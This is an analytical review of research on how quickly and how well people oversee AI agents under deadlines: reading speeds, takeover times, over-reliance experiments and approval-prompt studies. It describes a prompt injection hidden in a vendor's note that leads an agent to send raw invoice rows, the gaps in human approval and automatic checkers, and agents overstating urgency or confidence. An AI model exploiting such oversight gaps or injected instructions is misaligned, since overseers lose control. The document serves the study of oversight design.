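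When several agents share one person, answering one question delays the others. Suppose the person can answer only one question at a time. Task A is urgent, costing 4 per period of delay, and a search has a 75 per cent chance of resolving it. Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10 per cent chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 against 6.14 for answering B first. Adding task C, which costs 0.5 per period and which only the person can resolve, makes it better to answer B first, for an expected total of 7.36 against 7.65. The agent on task A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C.

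No score calculated from a task alone, such as a label marking it urgent, can therefore always put the questions in the right order. The paper's policy instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the best possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules, one of which was always to ask. Its advantage over a version that ignores the effect of sharing grew from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48. When language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks under both policies and searching was costly, the advantage averaged 11.2 per cent if the person was rarely available and disappeared if the person was always there.

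Every answer in the model is correct and takes one period, however difficult the question is. In the test with language models, a script took the person's place and returned the right answer. Agents in the model never proceed on a guess, so there is no timeout and no default. The model is a good guide to whose question should be answered first, but it can't show whether the person has had enough time to answer it.

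### When the experts have a backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), also from October, studies a language model that answers a stream of queries, with a confidence level for each answer. The system can accept an answer or send the query to a queue for expert review. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it accepts, each review and each round a query spends in the queue.

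Saketos and colleagues prove that the best rule is to send a query to the experts if the model's accuracy at its confidence level on that query is below 1 − M/E. E is the cost of a wrong answer, and M is the full cost of one more review, including the extra waiting it causes later. With E at $100,000 and M at $10,000, the system sends every query on which the model is less than 90 per cent accurate. If a backlog raises M to $30,000, the threshold falls to 70 per cent. A query on which the model is 80 per cent accurate would therefore go to an expert on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

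The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, and it gets evidence only when an expert completes a review. If it becomes too optimistic early on, it stops sending queries and never discovers the mistake. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, which makes it send more queries when there is little evidence. In a test with medical questions, the algorithm had to take the queue into account to keep costs low when queries accumulated, but doing so made no difference when the experts could clear each query before the next arrived. As in the previous model, the experts are always right. Every query also has the same waiting cost, so an emergency can't move to the front of the queue.

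### Who sets the deadline

A company can decide in advance some of the figures these calculations need, such as what a day of lost work is worth. In the storage case, though, the agent itself estimates how fast the damage is spreading and how likely its diagnosis is to be right. An engineer who doesn't have time to check the agent's explanation may not have time to check the deadline based on those estimates either.

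This matters even if the agent is honest. If waiting costs $1,000 a minute but the agent estimates $3,000, the calculation without a freeze favours acting alone, which has an expected loss of $20,000, compared with $14,000 for asking with the full explanation. Overestimating its own accuracy has the same effect. If the agent believes it is right 90 per cent of the time, acting alone appears to lose only $10,000, less than either way of asking without a freeze.

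Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give some reason to doubt such estimates. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, search for answers to 300 questions and state at each step how likely it was to succeed. Its estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all the steps made the average look accurate but hardly reduced the overconfidence at the end. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered more of the same questions correctly but overestimated its chances at every step, by about 25 points early on. These were short research questions rather than emergencies, and newer models may do better. Still, a model's stated confidence does not seem a safe basis for deciding whether to consult the overseer.

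One possible reply is that something other than the agent should set the deadline. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports that language models controlling a humanoid robot typically took one to six seconds to respond to a command, too slow for an emergency stop, and concludes that separate, deterministic monitors should enforce time-critical limits. A simple program in the storage system could likewise count the mismatches and estimate when they will reach the last clean copy. The engineer could check that estimate quickly, but the program would measure only how fast checksums fail. If the cause is a change of file format, nothing is being damaged and there is no deadline, so the engineer still has to understand the diagnosis to know whether the problem is urgent.

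The accuracy figures could come from past reviews instead of the agent's own statements, as in the system of Saketos and colleagues. This works for frequent decisions, but real emergencies are rare. At $1,000 a minute, the storage agent would need to be right more than 93.9 per cent of the time for acting alone to be better than freezing and asking in full. It would have to be right in 48 emergencies in a row before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it meets that threshold.

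I think the most useful response to the figures above would be to make the decision depend less on them, which happens when delay does little harm.

Without a freeze, an agent that overstates the harm twofold, at $2,000 a minute instead of $1,000, already has reason to act alone, whereas with a freeze it would have to overstate the harm sixteenfold. Exaggeration also costs less with a freeze, since an unnecessary one costs $2,000. But the freeze is worth its price only if waiting costs more than about $200 a minute on average. If waiting costs $1,000 a minute when an alarm is real, the freeze is no longer worthwhile once four in five alarms are false.

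According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a system that hands control to a person should state the hazard it has detected, the time remaining and the available actions. An engineer who sees "eight minutes left, or about an hour if you freeze writes" can choose the freeze without first diagnosing the problem. A freeze provides only time, though, and Mirsky and colleagues note that the person also needs context and expertise.

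Sometimes there is no cheap way to delay, and only the agent can tell how much time is left. The company can then set a limit that the agent's estimates cannot override. Scerri and colleagues added such constraints to their own system, which let users forbid particular actions or insist on making certain decisions themselves. A rule for the storage agent might forbid it to choose between running and restoring without an answer. If delay costs $3,000 a minute and the engineer replies to the short message, this rule costs an average of $5,000 per alarm if the agent really is right 80 per cent of the time. It saves money if the agent is really right less than 75 per cent of the time.

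## How fast people read, understand and answer

The storage example gives the engineer five minutes to read 1,200 words, three to understand them and one to decide and reply. Those figures are illustrative, but researchers have timed people doing similar tasks. Most of their subjects were students, volunteers on software forums or drivers, so the results give only a rough idea of how an on-call engineer would perform.

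### Reading speed

Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies covering 18,573 participants. It estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, and that most fall between 175 and 300. At those rates, reading the agent's 1,200 words takes four to almost seven of the eight minutes available.

Technical text takes longer to read. Fiction readers average 260 words a minute, and Brysbaert attributes the slower reading of non-fiction to its longer words. Harder text also slows readers. He describes several tests in which students read short paragraphs and mark a word that does not fit. University students read primary-school-level paragraphs at about 310 words a minute. With college-level paragraphs, first-year students averaged 212 in a ten-minute test, and students taking a different six-minute test averaged between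 130 and 154.

Miles Tinker, the psychologist who used the easy paragraphs, objected that the odd words in the harder tests were too difficult to notice in normal reading. But the harder tests may be the better comparison for an overseer, because checking an agent's explanation partly means looking for something that does not fit. The 1,200 words take about five minutes and forty seconds to read at 212 words a minute, and more than nine minutes at 130, which is longer than the engineer has in total.

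Older readers and people reading English as a second language are also slower on average. An agent that estimates reading time from the average will therefore be wrong about many overseers, and it may not be able to tell which ones.

### Reading against the clock

An engineer with a deadline could try to read faster. If noticing the message, understanding it and replying still take six minutes, the engineer has two minutes left to read it and would need to read 600 words a minute.

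There is a physical reason to doubt that anyone can read very fast with full understanding. The eye takes in text during brief pauses. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation that four pauses a second, with seven letters read clearly in each, allow 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a 2016 review by Keith Rayner and four other reading researchers, concludes that speed trades off against accuracy, and that people are unlikely to go from about 250 words a minute to between 500 and 750 and still understand a text as well. Skimming gives moderate comprehension, which may be enough when the reader doesn't need to understand the text thoroughly.

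Smaller increases in reading speed may reduce comprehension less. In *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?*, a dissertation at the University of Wuppertal, Schwalm (2025) set the pace directly instead of asking people to hurry. The screen showed a paragraph in grey with one line in black, and the black line moved down at a fixed speed. In the first experiment, 42 native English speakers read true-life stories of about 600 words and answered six multiple-choice questions on each. They read two stories at their own pace, which averaged 273 words a minute, and the rest at set speeds.

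| Reading speed (words a minute) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Own pace | 56% |
| 225 | 58% |
| 270 | 56% |
| 350 | 58% |
| 360 | 57% |
| 405 | 49% |

Schwalm takes this as evidence against a universal trade-off between speed and comprehension. The result is compatible with the main claim of the 2016 review, which concerns doubling or tripling reading speed, because 360 words a minute is only about a third faster than these readers' usual pace. At 360 words a minute, the engineer reads the long explanation 100 seconds faster but still finishes more than a minute late.

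Comprehension can be modest even at a normal reading pace. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25 per cent. If readers guessed at random when they did not know an answer, they knew about 41 per cent of the answers at their own pace and 32 per cent at the highest speed, even though the stories were easy, at the reading level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old. The questions tested memory, whereas an engineer can look back at the agent's message, but looking back takes time.

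In another of Schwalm's experiments, people reading in a second language lost comprehension even at moderate increases in speed. In a third, German speakers read in their own language at up to one and a half times their usual speed. Their general comprehension did not fall significantly, but they spent less time rereading words that made no sense in context. A hurried engineer might likewise follow the agent's argument but miss a detail that contradicts it, such as a list of affected folders that all belong to the design department.

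### Answering in under a minute

Reading is only part of the time needed to answer a question. In *Nanomentoring*, Drosos, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) timed people from when a question appeared to when they submitted an answer. The researchers, who work at the software company Autodesk, collected 204 recent forum questions about Microsoft Word and Fusion 360, the company's 3D design program. They chose 68 that looked answerable in less than a minute because they were short and clear and had no long videos. These averaged 66 words, including the title.

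The 28 participants had experience answering such questions, and typically did so online every week. Each saw 20 questions about the program they knew and replied by typing or recording audio. An alert appeared after a minute, but they could take as long as they liked. They could also press a button to say they had no idea what the next step should be.

| Outcome | Share of 560 attempts | Median time |
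|---|---|---|
| Answered | 52% | 53 seconds in total: 28 before starting to answer, 19 answering |
| "No idea" | 48% | 28 seconds |

(The medians for the two stages do not add up to the median total, because each is the middle value of its own set of times.)

A person can give a useful-looking answer in under a minute when the question is short, on a familiar subject and already on the screen. Drosos and colleagues say more than half of the questions could be answered in under 60 seconds. That slightly overstates the result, because participants answered 52 per cent of the questions however long they took, and answers about Word took 62 seconds on average.

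Almost half of the attempts failed, even though the researchers had chosen quick questions and experienced helpers. Some participants worked on a different operating system or had never used the feature in question. Participants ranked access to related files and reference material first among the things that would have made the questions easier. The median participant thought it would have helped with 65 per cent of the questions, compared with about 32 per cent for more text. One wanted the asker's design file because pictures of it were rarely enough. This suggests that an agent with a little time to prepare should attach evidence, such as a link to the affected folders, before adding more explanation.

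A quick "I don't know" is useful because it leaves more time to pass the question to someone else. But an approval prompt with only "allow" and "refuse" buttons doesn't offer that answer, so an engineer who doesn't know must guess or stay silent. If they stay silent, the agent gets no information until the prompt times out.

The agent could also ask several people at once. If each has a 52 per cent chance of being able to answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one can answer is 77 per cent with two people and 89 per cent with three. The true figures are probably lower, since a question that stumps one expert is more likely to stump the next.

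The study can also be used to check the storage example. Participants took a median of 28 seconds to read a question and work out what to say before they began to answer. For a 66-word question, that is about 143 words a minute, well below normal reading speed. At that rate, reading and understanding 1,200 words would take a little over eight minutes and 300 words about two, close to the example's eight and two. Using the average time of 34 seconds, the long explanation would take ten minutes. Applying a rate from 66 words to 1,200 is risky. The rate also comes from questions that the helpers could answer, so it is more likely to be too fast than too slow for an engineer with a large inferential gap.

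The study's main weakness is that nobody checked the answers. Participants rated their own helpfulness, at a median of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the people who had asked the questions took no part. Drosos and colleagues argue that participants were not overrating themselves, since they often admitted that they could not help. Those admissions show that people can recognise a question outside their knowledge, but not that their other answers were right. Some participants said they would have liked to try out their advice before sending it. The study also cannot establish how many answers were informed, because it did not change the facts behind a question to see whether the answer changed.

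These times also don't include finding a helper. Drosos and colleagues cite a median wait of nearly 11 hours for a response on open-source software forums. An engineer on call should respond much faster, but such a long wait suggests that for short questions, most of the delay comes before anyone starts reading.

### Taking back the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem but have much less time. The car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of these takeovers, nearly all in simulators. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after the signal or the hazard appeared. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest after a warning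 that counted down from 60 seconds.

Drivers took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over when they were holding a phone or other device, and 2.54 seconds when they were not. In experiments that compared drivers' first and second takeovers, the second was about one second faster, which suggests that an overseer who has rehearsed an emergency would also respond sooner.

Drivers take longer to understand the road than to touch the controls. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated which were faster or slower than their own. They got better at placing the cars as viewing time increased, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their judgement of relative speed was still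 improving at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues think these times may be too short for real driving, because the traffic was simple and nobody was drowsy or busy with something else.

Drivers can therefore take control several times faster than they can work out what is happening. Partly for this reason, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show how safe a takeover is. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) gives an example from a simulator study of 97 people. Participants who had been using a phone often kept using it as they started to drive. They took over sooner, but may not have understood what the road required of them. Few participants checked their mirrors. International rules for one type of automated car give the driver ten seconds to take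 over, and some participants needed longer.

The absolute times for drivers do not apply to the storage engineer, because a driver can look at the road, while the engineer has to read a message about events that have already happened. But the warning about measurement still applies, because a log of how quickly overseers respond, like a record of when drivers put a hand on the wheel, shows when they acted and not whether they understood the situation.

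Drivers who had more time before the hazard took 1.35 seconds longer to respond in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers given very little time tend to overreact, and that more time improves the outcome up to a point. Beyond that point results get worse, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. An agent that exaggerates the urgency of its question may therefore get a quicker but worse reply. Asking at the first sign of trouble, which the models of delay often favour, could teach the engineer to ignore the agent.

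Liang and colleagues also point out that most drivers respond within a few seconds but some take much longer, so a system that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little. They propose predicting how long a particular driver needs and adding a buffer. For a deference query, this would mean comparing the time available with how long a slow reply from the person on call would take, not a typical one.

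### Feeling that one understands

The driving studies give some reason to doubt that overseers would know when they had understood enough. Without knowing that, they could not reliably judge whether to keep reading or say that they had run out of time. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people's sense of having had enough time was not significantly related to how accurately they placed the cars, although a sample of about 30 could easily miss a weak relation. In an earlier pilot, seven people watched similar scenes and pressed a key once they felt able to take over safely. They generally found 12 seconds sufficient, but judgements of speed in the later experiment were still improving well after that. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, which concerns people who supervise automated cars from a distance, reports that noticing a hidden hazard takes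 about 8 seconds and that understanding what other road users are doing takes longer.

Psychologists have found a similar gap with explanations. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. Students rated their understanding of everyday devices, wrote a detailed explanation of how each one worked, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices made them notice what they did not know.

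The illusion affects knowledge of how causes and effects fit together, and researchers have not found it for plain facts or procedures. An engineer can therefore probably judge well whether they know which folders are affected or how to freeze writes. They are worse at judging whether they understand why copying would spread the damage, which is the part of the agent's explanation that most needs checking. Expertise may weaken the illusion, though the evidence is limited.

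One remedy is to ask the engineer for a short explanation before accepting an approval. Experiments on political opinions suggest that asking people how a policy would work exposes gaps in their understanding, while asking for their reasons can leave them as confident as before. "How would a freeze stop the damage?" is therefore a better question than "Why do you approve?" The helpers in the nanomentoring study took a median of 19 seconds to type or speak an answer, so a one-sentence explanation might take about as long. That would be a small part of an eight-minute emergency but most of a thirty-second one. Some mistakes would still get through, because an engineer could explain perfectly how a freeze works and still have forgotten about the format change.

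### What different lengths of time allow

The table below excludes the time a person takes to notice the question. "Measured" means researchers timed people doing the task, and "extrapolated" means the entry extends a measured rate to a longer task or is based on judgement.

| Time | Reading | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | About 120 words, calculated from Brysbaert's average | Say "I don't know" to a short question, or read one and be ready to answer. Measured by Drosos and colleagues, with medians of 28 seconds |
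| 2 minutes | About 480 words, calculated from the same average | Answer a 66-word question on a familiar subject, with about a minute to spare. Measured by Drosos and colleagues, but nobody checked the answers |
| 10 minutes | About 2,100 words of college-level text. Measured in a test that Brysbaert describes | Read and understand 1,200 to 1,400 words about a familiar system. Extrapolated from 66-word questions |
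| 1 hour | About 14,000 words. Extrapolated from the average, with no allowance for tiredness | Open the affected files, test the agent's diagnosis and ask colleagues whether anything has changed. Extrapolated, with no timings behind it |

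## Experiments on decisions made with machine help under a deadline

Timing people doesn't show whether more time would have improved their answers, so researchers give people the same task with different amounts of time. In most of these experiments, a computer recommends a decision and a person accepts or rejects it, like the on-call engineer when the storage agent proposes a freeze. The advice in the older experiments came from simulated systems or from models far weaker than those of late 2026, so its accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of current agents. How people treated the advice when they were in a hurry is more likely to apply to current agents.

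### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. Under one rule, an alien with thirst, a migraine, bloating and low blood pressure should get tranquilizers. Low blood pressure might not be listed, in which case the participant had to infer it from another rule. Of the five medicines, the best earned one point and an acceptable second choice earned half a point.

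A simulated AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason. It picked the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second choice 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so a person who always obeyed it would score 0.70 on average. Some participants saw the advice together with the question. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mixture of the two, and a fourth got no advice.

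To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen. One counted down the whole shift. The other counted down 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers with no consequence for the participant.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. People who had worked with the clocks stayed fast in later shifts without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. This carryover also suggests that an overseer who spends the morning on urgent questions may then hurry through the ones that can wait. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, with or without the clocks. In the results below, over-reliance is how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or only second best.

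| Advice | Score: no clocks | Score: clocks | Seconds: no clocks | Seconds: clocks | Over-reliance: no clocks | Over-reliance: clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Before own answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When the advice came first, time pressure nearly halved the time people spent on each alien and raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points, yet their average score barely moved. The advice was usually right, so a person who stops checking it moves towards a score of 0.70. People without advice fell to 0.51 under time pressure, which is worse than always following the advice would have done. Judged by average score alone, hurrying the people who saw the advice first looks almost harmless. The over-reliance figures come closer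 to testing whether answers were informed, because they count only the cases in which the right answer differed from the recommended one.

Having people answer before they saw the machine's recommendation kept over-reliance at 44 per cent under time pressure and took about a third longer. In the storage case, the agent would send its evidence and ask for the engineer's view before saying that it recommends a freeze. If this also added a third to the five minutes that the short explanation takes, the extra step would take about 100 seconds, and the engineer has three minutes to spare.

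Having to answer before seeing the AI's advice did not help everyone equally. Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first ten minutes usually did so in the next ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this half of the participants scored 70 per cent when they had to answer first and 55 per cent when they saw the advice first. The other half did equally well either way and were quicker with the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the display to the person. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would over-rely, so a system would have to learn this from a person's past answers, and an overseer who gets one real emergency a year would provide few of them.

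The puzzles also left out the main reason for consulting a person, which is that the person may know something that isn't on the screen. Participants could see everything they needed, so the experiment cannot show whether a hurried engineer would still remember hearing about the format change.

### Time before the advice and time after it

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a problem before giving a first answer from the time they had to settle on a final answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to settle on a final answer. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task.

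Less time made people follow the AI more in one experiment and less in the other. Anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one meets and adjust from there, would explain both results, because hurried people stop adjusting sooner. They end up near the advice if it comes first, and near their own answer if that comes first. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but Cao and colleagues did find that people generally stuck to their initial responses. If anchoring is the cause, the storage engineer could err in either direction. A recommendation in the headline would make approval more likely, while an engineer who has already dismissed the message as a false alarm may not have time to be persuaded otherwise.

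Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Showing them more of the reasoning behind it improved their accuracy but did not fully offset the effect of the shorter limit.

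Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested still shorter limits on 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Playing drone operators, participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. The researchers expected haste to increase reliance on the AI, but the only effect on decisions they report is that of the scenario. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where the case for attacking was clear, 2 per cent where the case against was clear, and 60 per cent of dilemmas. They also rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings fell slightly, from 75 to 69 when an AI advised them and from 73 to 71 when they had less time. Participants who ran out of time moved on to the next scenario, so the default was in effect inaction, which in the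 dilemmas could leave allied troops in danger. Salatino and colleagues do not report how often participants ran out of time.

Time pressure can improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and matched or beat its performance. This is a weak reason for a company to hurry its overseers, because the gain comes from the person judging less. That helps only where the machine can already decide well alone, and in that case it hardly needs to ask.

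A 12-second limit in one experiment is hard to compare with a 60-second limit in another. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that a time limit does not necessarily create pressure, and describes ways to calculate pressure from the time available and the time required. By that reasoning, the alien puzzles and the storage case involve similar time pressure. The puzzles had a 60-second limit, which is 70 to 80 per cent of the 76 to 86 seconds people took without time pressure. The engineer with the long explanation has eight minutes for an eleven-minute task, or 73 per cent of the time required.

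### When a mistake costs money

People might take more care when they are penalized for errors. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had about 300 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task that people get right only 55 per cent of the time without help. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. For one set of reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For a second set they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and for a third they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

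The threat of losing money made people less likely to keep a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it, by 6 per cent when the AI gave no explanation and by 8 per cent when its advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. The time limit did the most harm to people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, making them worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The explanations could support either verdict, so readers needed time to find the weak points.

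People spent an average of 30 seconds on a review with no time limit and 20 seconds with a 30-second limit. The countdown shortened the average review by a third, even though the limit equaled the average time people took without one. An agent that puts a running clock in its message could shorten its overseer's review in the same way.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that participants checked automated advice more and rejected wrong advice more often on high-risk missions, though their workload was also heavier. This is compatible with the earlier result if raising the stakes helps only people who have some means of checking. A participant worried about a hotel review could only read it again, while the engineer can at least open the affected folders.

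### Ten minutes with a language model

An overseer faced with a long message can also ask a language model to summarise it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this kind of help on 393 people. Each acted as a city councillor and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, using seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability. They had 10 or 30 minutes, while pilot participants with no time limit took about 20. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could answer questions about the documents. The essay score mainly counts valid arguments and references to the sources.

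| Access to the chatbot | Score after 10 minutes | Score after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| All the time | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who started with the chatbot wrote better essays than people who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better, but the gaps between individual groups were too small to be reliable. An overseer should probably start from the summary if they have ten minutes and read the evidence first if they have an hour.

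The better essays did not reflect better understanding. After 10 minutes, every group recalled the main idea of about two of the seven documents and correctly judged about half of eight factual statements, with "I don't know" counted as an error. The chatbot supplied arguments that its users could repeat. A rushed overseer with an AI summary could likewise send the agent a well-argued reply without understanding the problem, and a colleague reading the reply could not tell.

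### Checking what an agent wants to do

The three 2026 experiments below had people review an agent's work, but none set a deadline. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports small studies of people checking an agent that browses the web. In the last study, 12 people used a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Overseers who save time this way could therefore see less reason to spend it on further checking.

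In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The requests alone did not show the danger. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Misled by instructions hidden in a vendor's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

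| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Difference in percentage points | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 37 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 47 | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 55 | 39 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 62 | 33 s |

The difference between the approval rates for safe and unsafe requests roughly measures how informed the answers were. It would be 100 points if every answer followed the facts, and zero if people approved both kinds equally often. Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence, which took time to read. A reviewer with only 20 seconds would have to decide on little more than the short description. The last display has the same facts as the log but joins them into one statement, for example that the agent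 built the attachment from raw invoice rows. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, but with 20 people per display, its apparent safety advantage is too uncertain to rely on.

People can distinguish to some extent between actions a task requires and actions that go beyond it, even when they answer very quickly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people with no software background took an average of eight seconds to approve or refuse each of an assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day. They approved 94 per cent of the actions that their tasks required and 40 per cent of those that went beyond them. An unrequested call to the airport was allowed by 88 per cent, but only 21 per cent allowed a public post that the user was travelling. The actions were everyday matters that needed no explanation.

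Yan also tested pre-authorisation. Another 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions at the moment of action. They approved 67 per cent of the actions that came back to them and went beyond the tasks. The comparison with the first group is imperfect, because this group saw only the actions that its own rules sent back. Even so, an engineer who could have settled the freeze a month ahead might well have written "ask me", and would then have the same eight minutes to answer.

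### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a much larger experiment, which is the closest to a direct test of the informed answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for replacing most approval prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with an automatic checker by default. The checker, called auto mode, is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

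The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command had no effect. The company compared the testers' answers with the checker's verdicts on the same commands. Two of the four inner figures below come from Anthropic, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

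| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The swap changes only the decisive fact. A tester who approved a clearly dangerous command would presumably have approved a harmless one too, so at least 86 per cent of the answers were uninformed. The true share is probably a little higher, because some of the 143 testers may have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3 per cent of ordinary prompts.

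Using the testers alongside the checker would have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level. The likely reason is habituation, in which people stop reading a kind of message they have approved many times. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes a similar change among people reviewing code written by AI agents, who approve more and scrutinise less over time. But Anthropic does not say in its article whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in each session. If it did not, testers who had already seen 50 prompts may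 have differed from the others in ways that also affected their answers, such as working faster.

Anthropic was testing its own product to justify a change it wanted to make, and the same article promotes the extra work users get done when fewer prompts interrupt them. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps does not keep them safe, but points out that a checker with an 89 per cent success rate would still let 11 per cent of these commands through. The article does not report how often the checker would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The missing figure affects the comparison between the checker and the testers more than the finding about the testers.

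It's harder to know how the test environment affected the answers. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and some may have been careless because they assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. Higher stakes improved people's answers in one of the experiments above and worsened them in another, so developers guarding their own files might not do much better.

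Anthropic describes no deadline, so the 86 per cent measures how people answer when they could have taken longer. More time would not have helped a tester who had stopped reading, and the engineer who taps "approve" after forty seconds may have the same problem. An urgent deference query should be rarer than a routine prompt and may attract more attention, but that advantage disappears if it arrives in the same window, with the same buttons, as the fifty prompts before it.

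Spotting a dangerous command is also easier than judging an unfamiliar question, because the danger is in the text of the prompt. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the full log approved 25 per cent of unsafe requests when the problem was visible in the request itself, and 36 per cent when they had to trace it through earlier steps. The groups were small, but the difference is in the expected direction. In the storage case, someone who understood "freeze writes" or "restore backup" perfectly would still not learn of the format change from those words. The testers' 13.6 per cent is therefore more likely too high than too low as an estimate of how many people would catch that kind of mistake.

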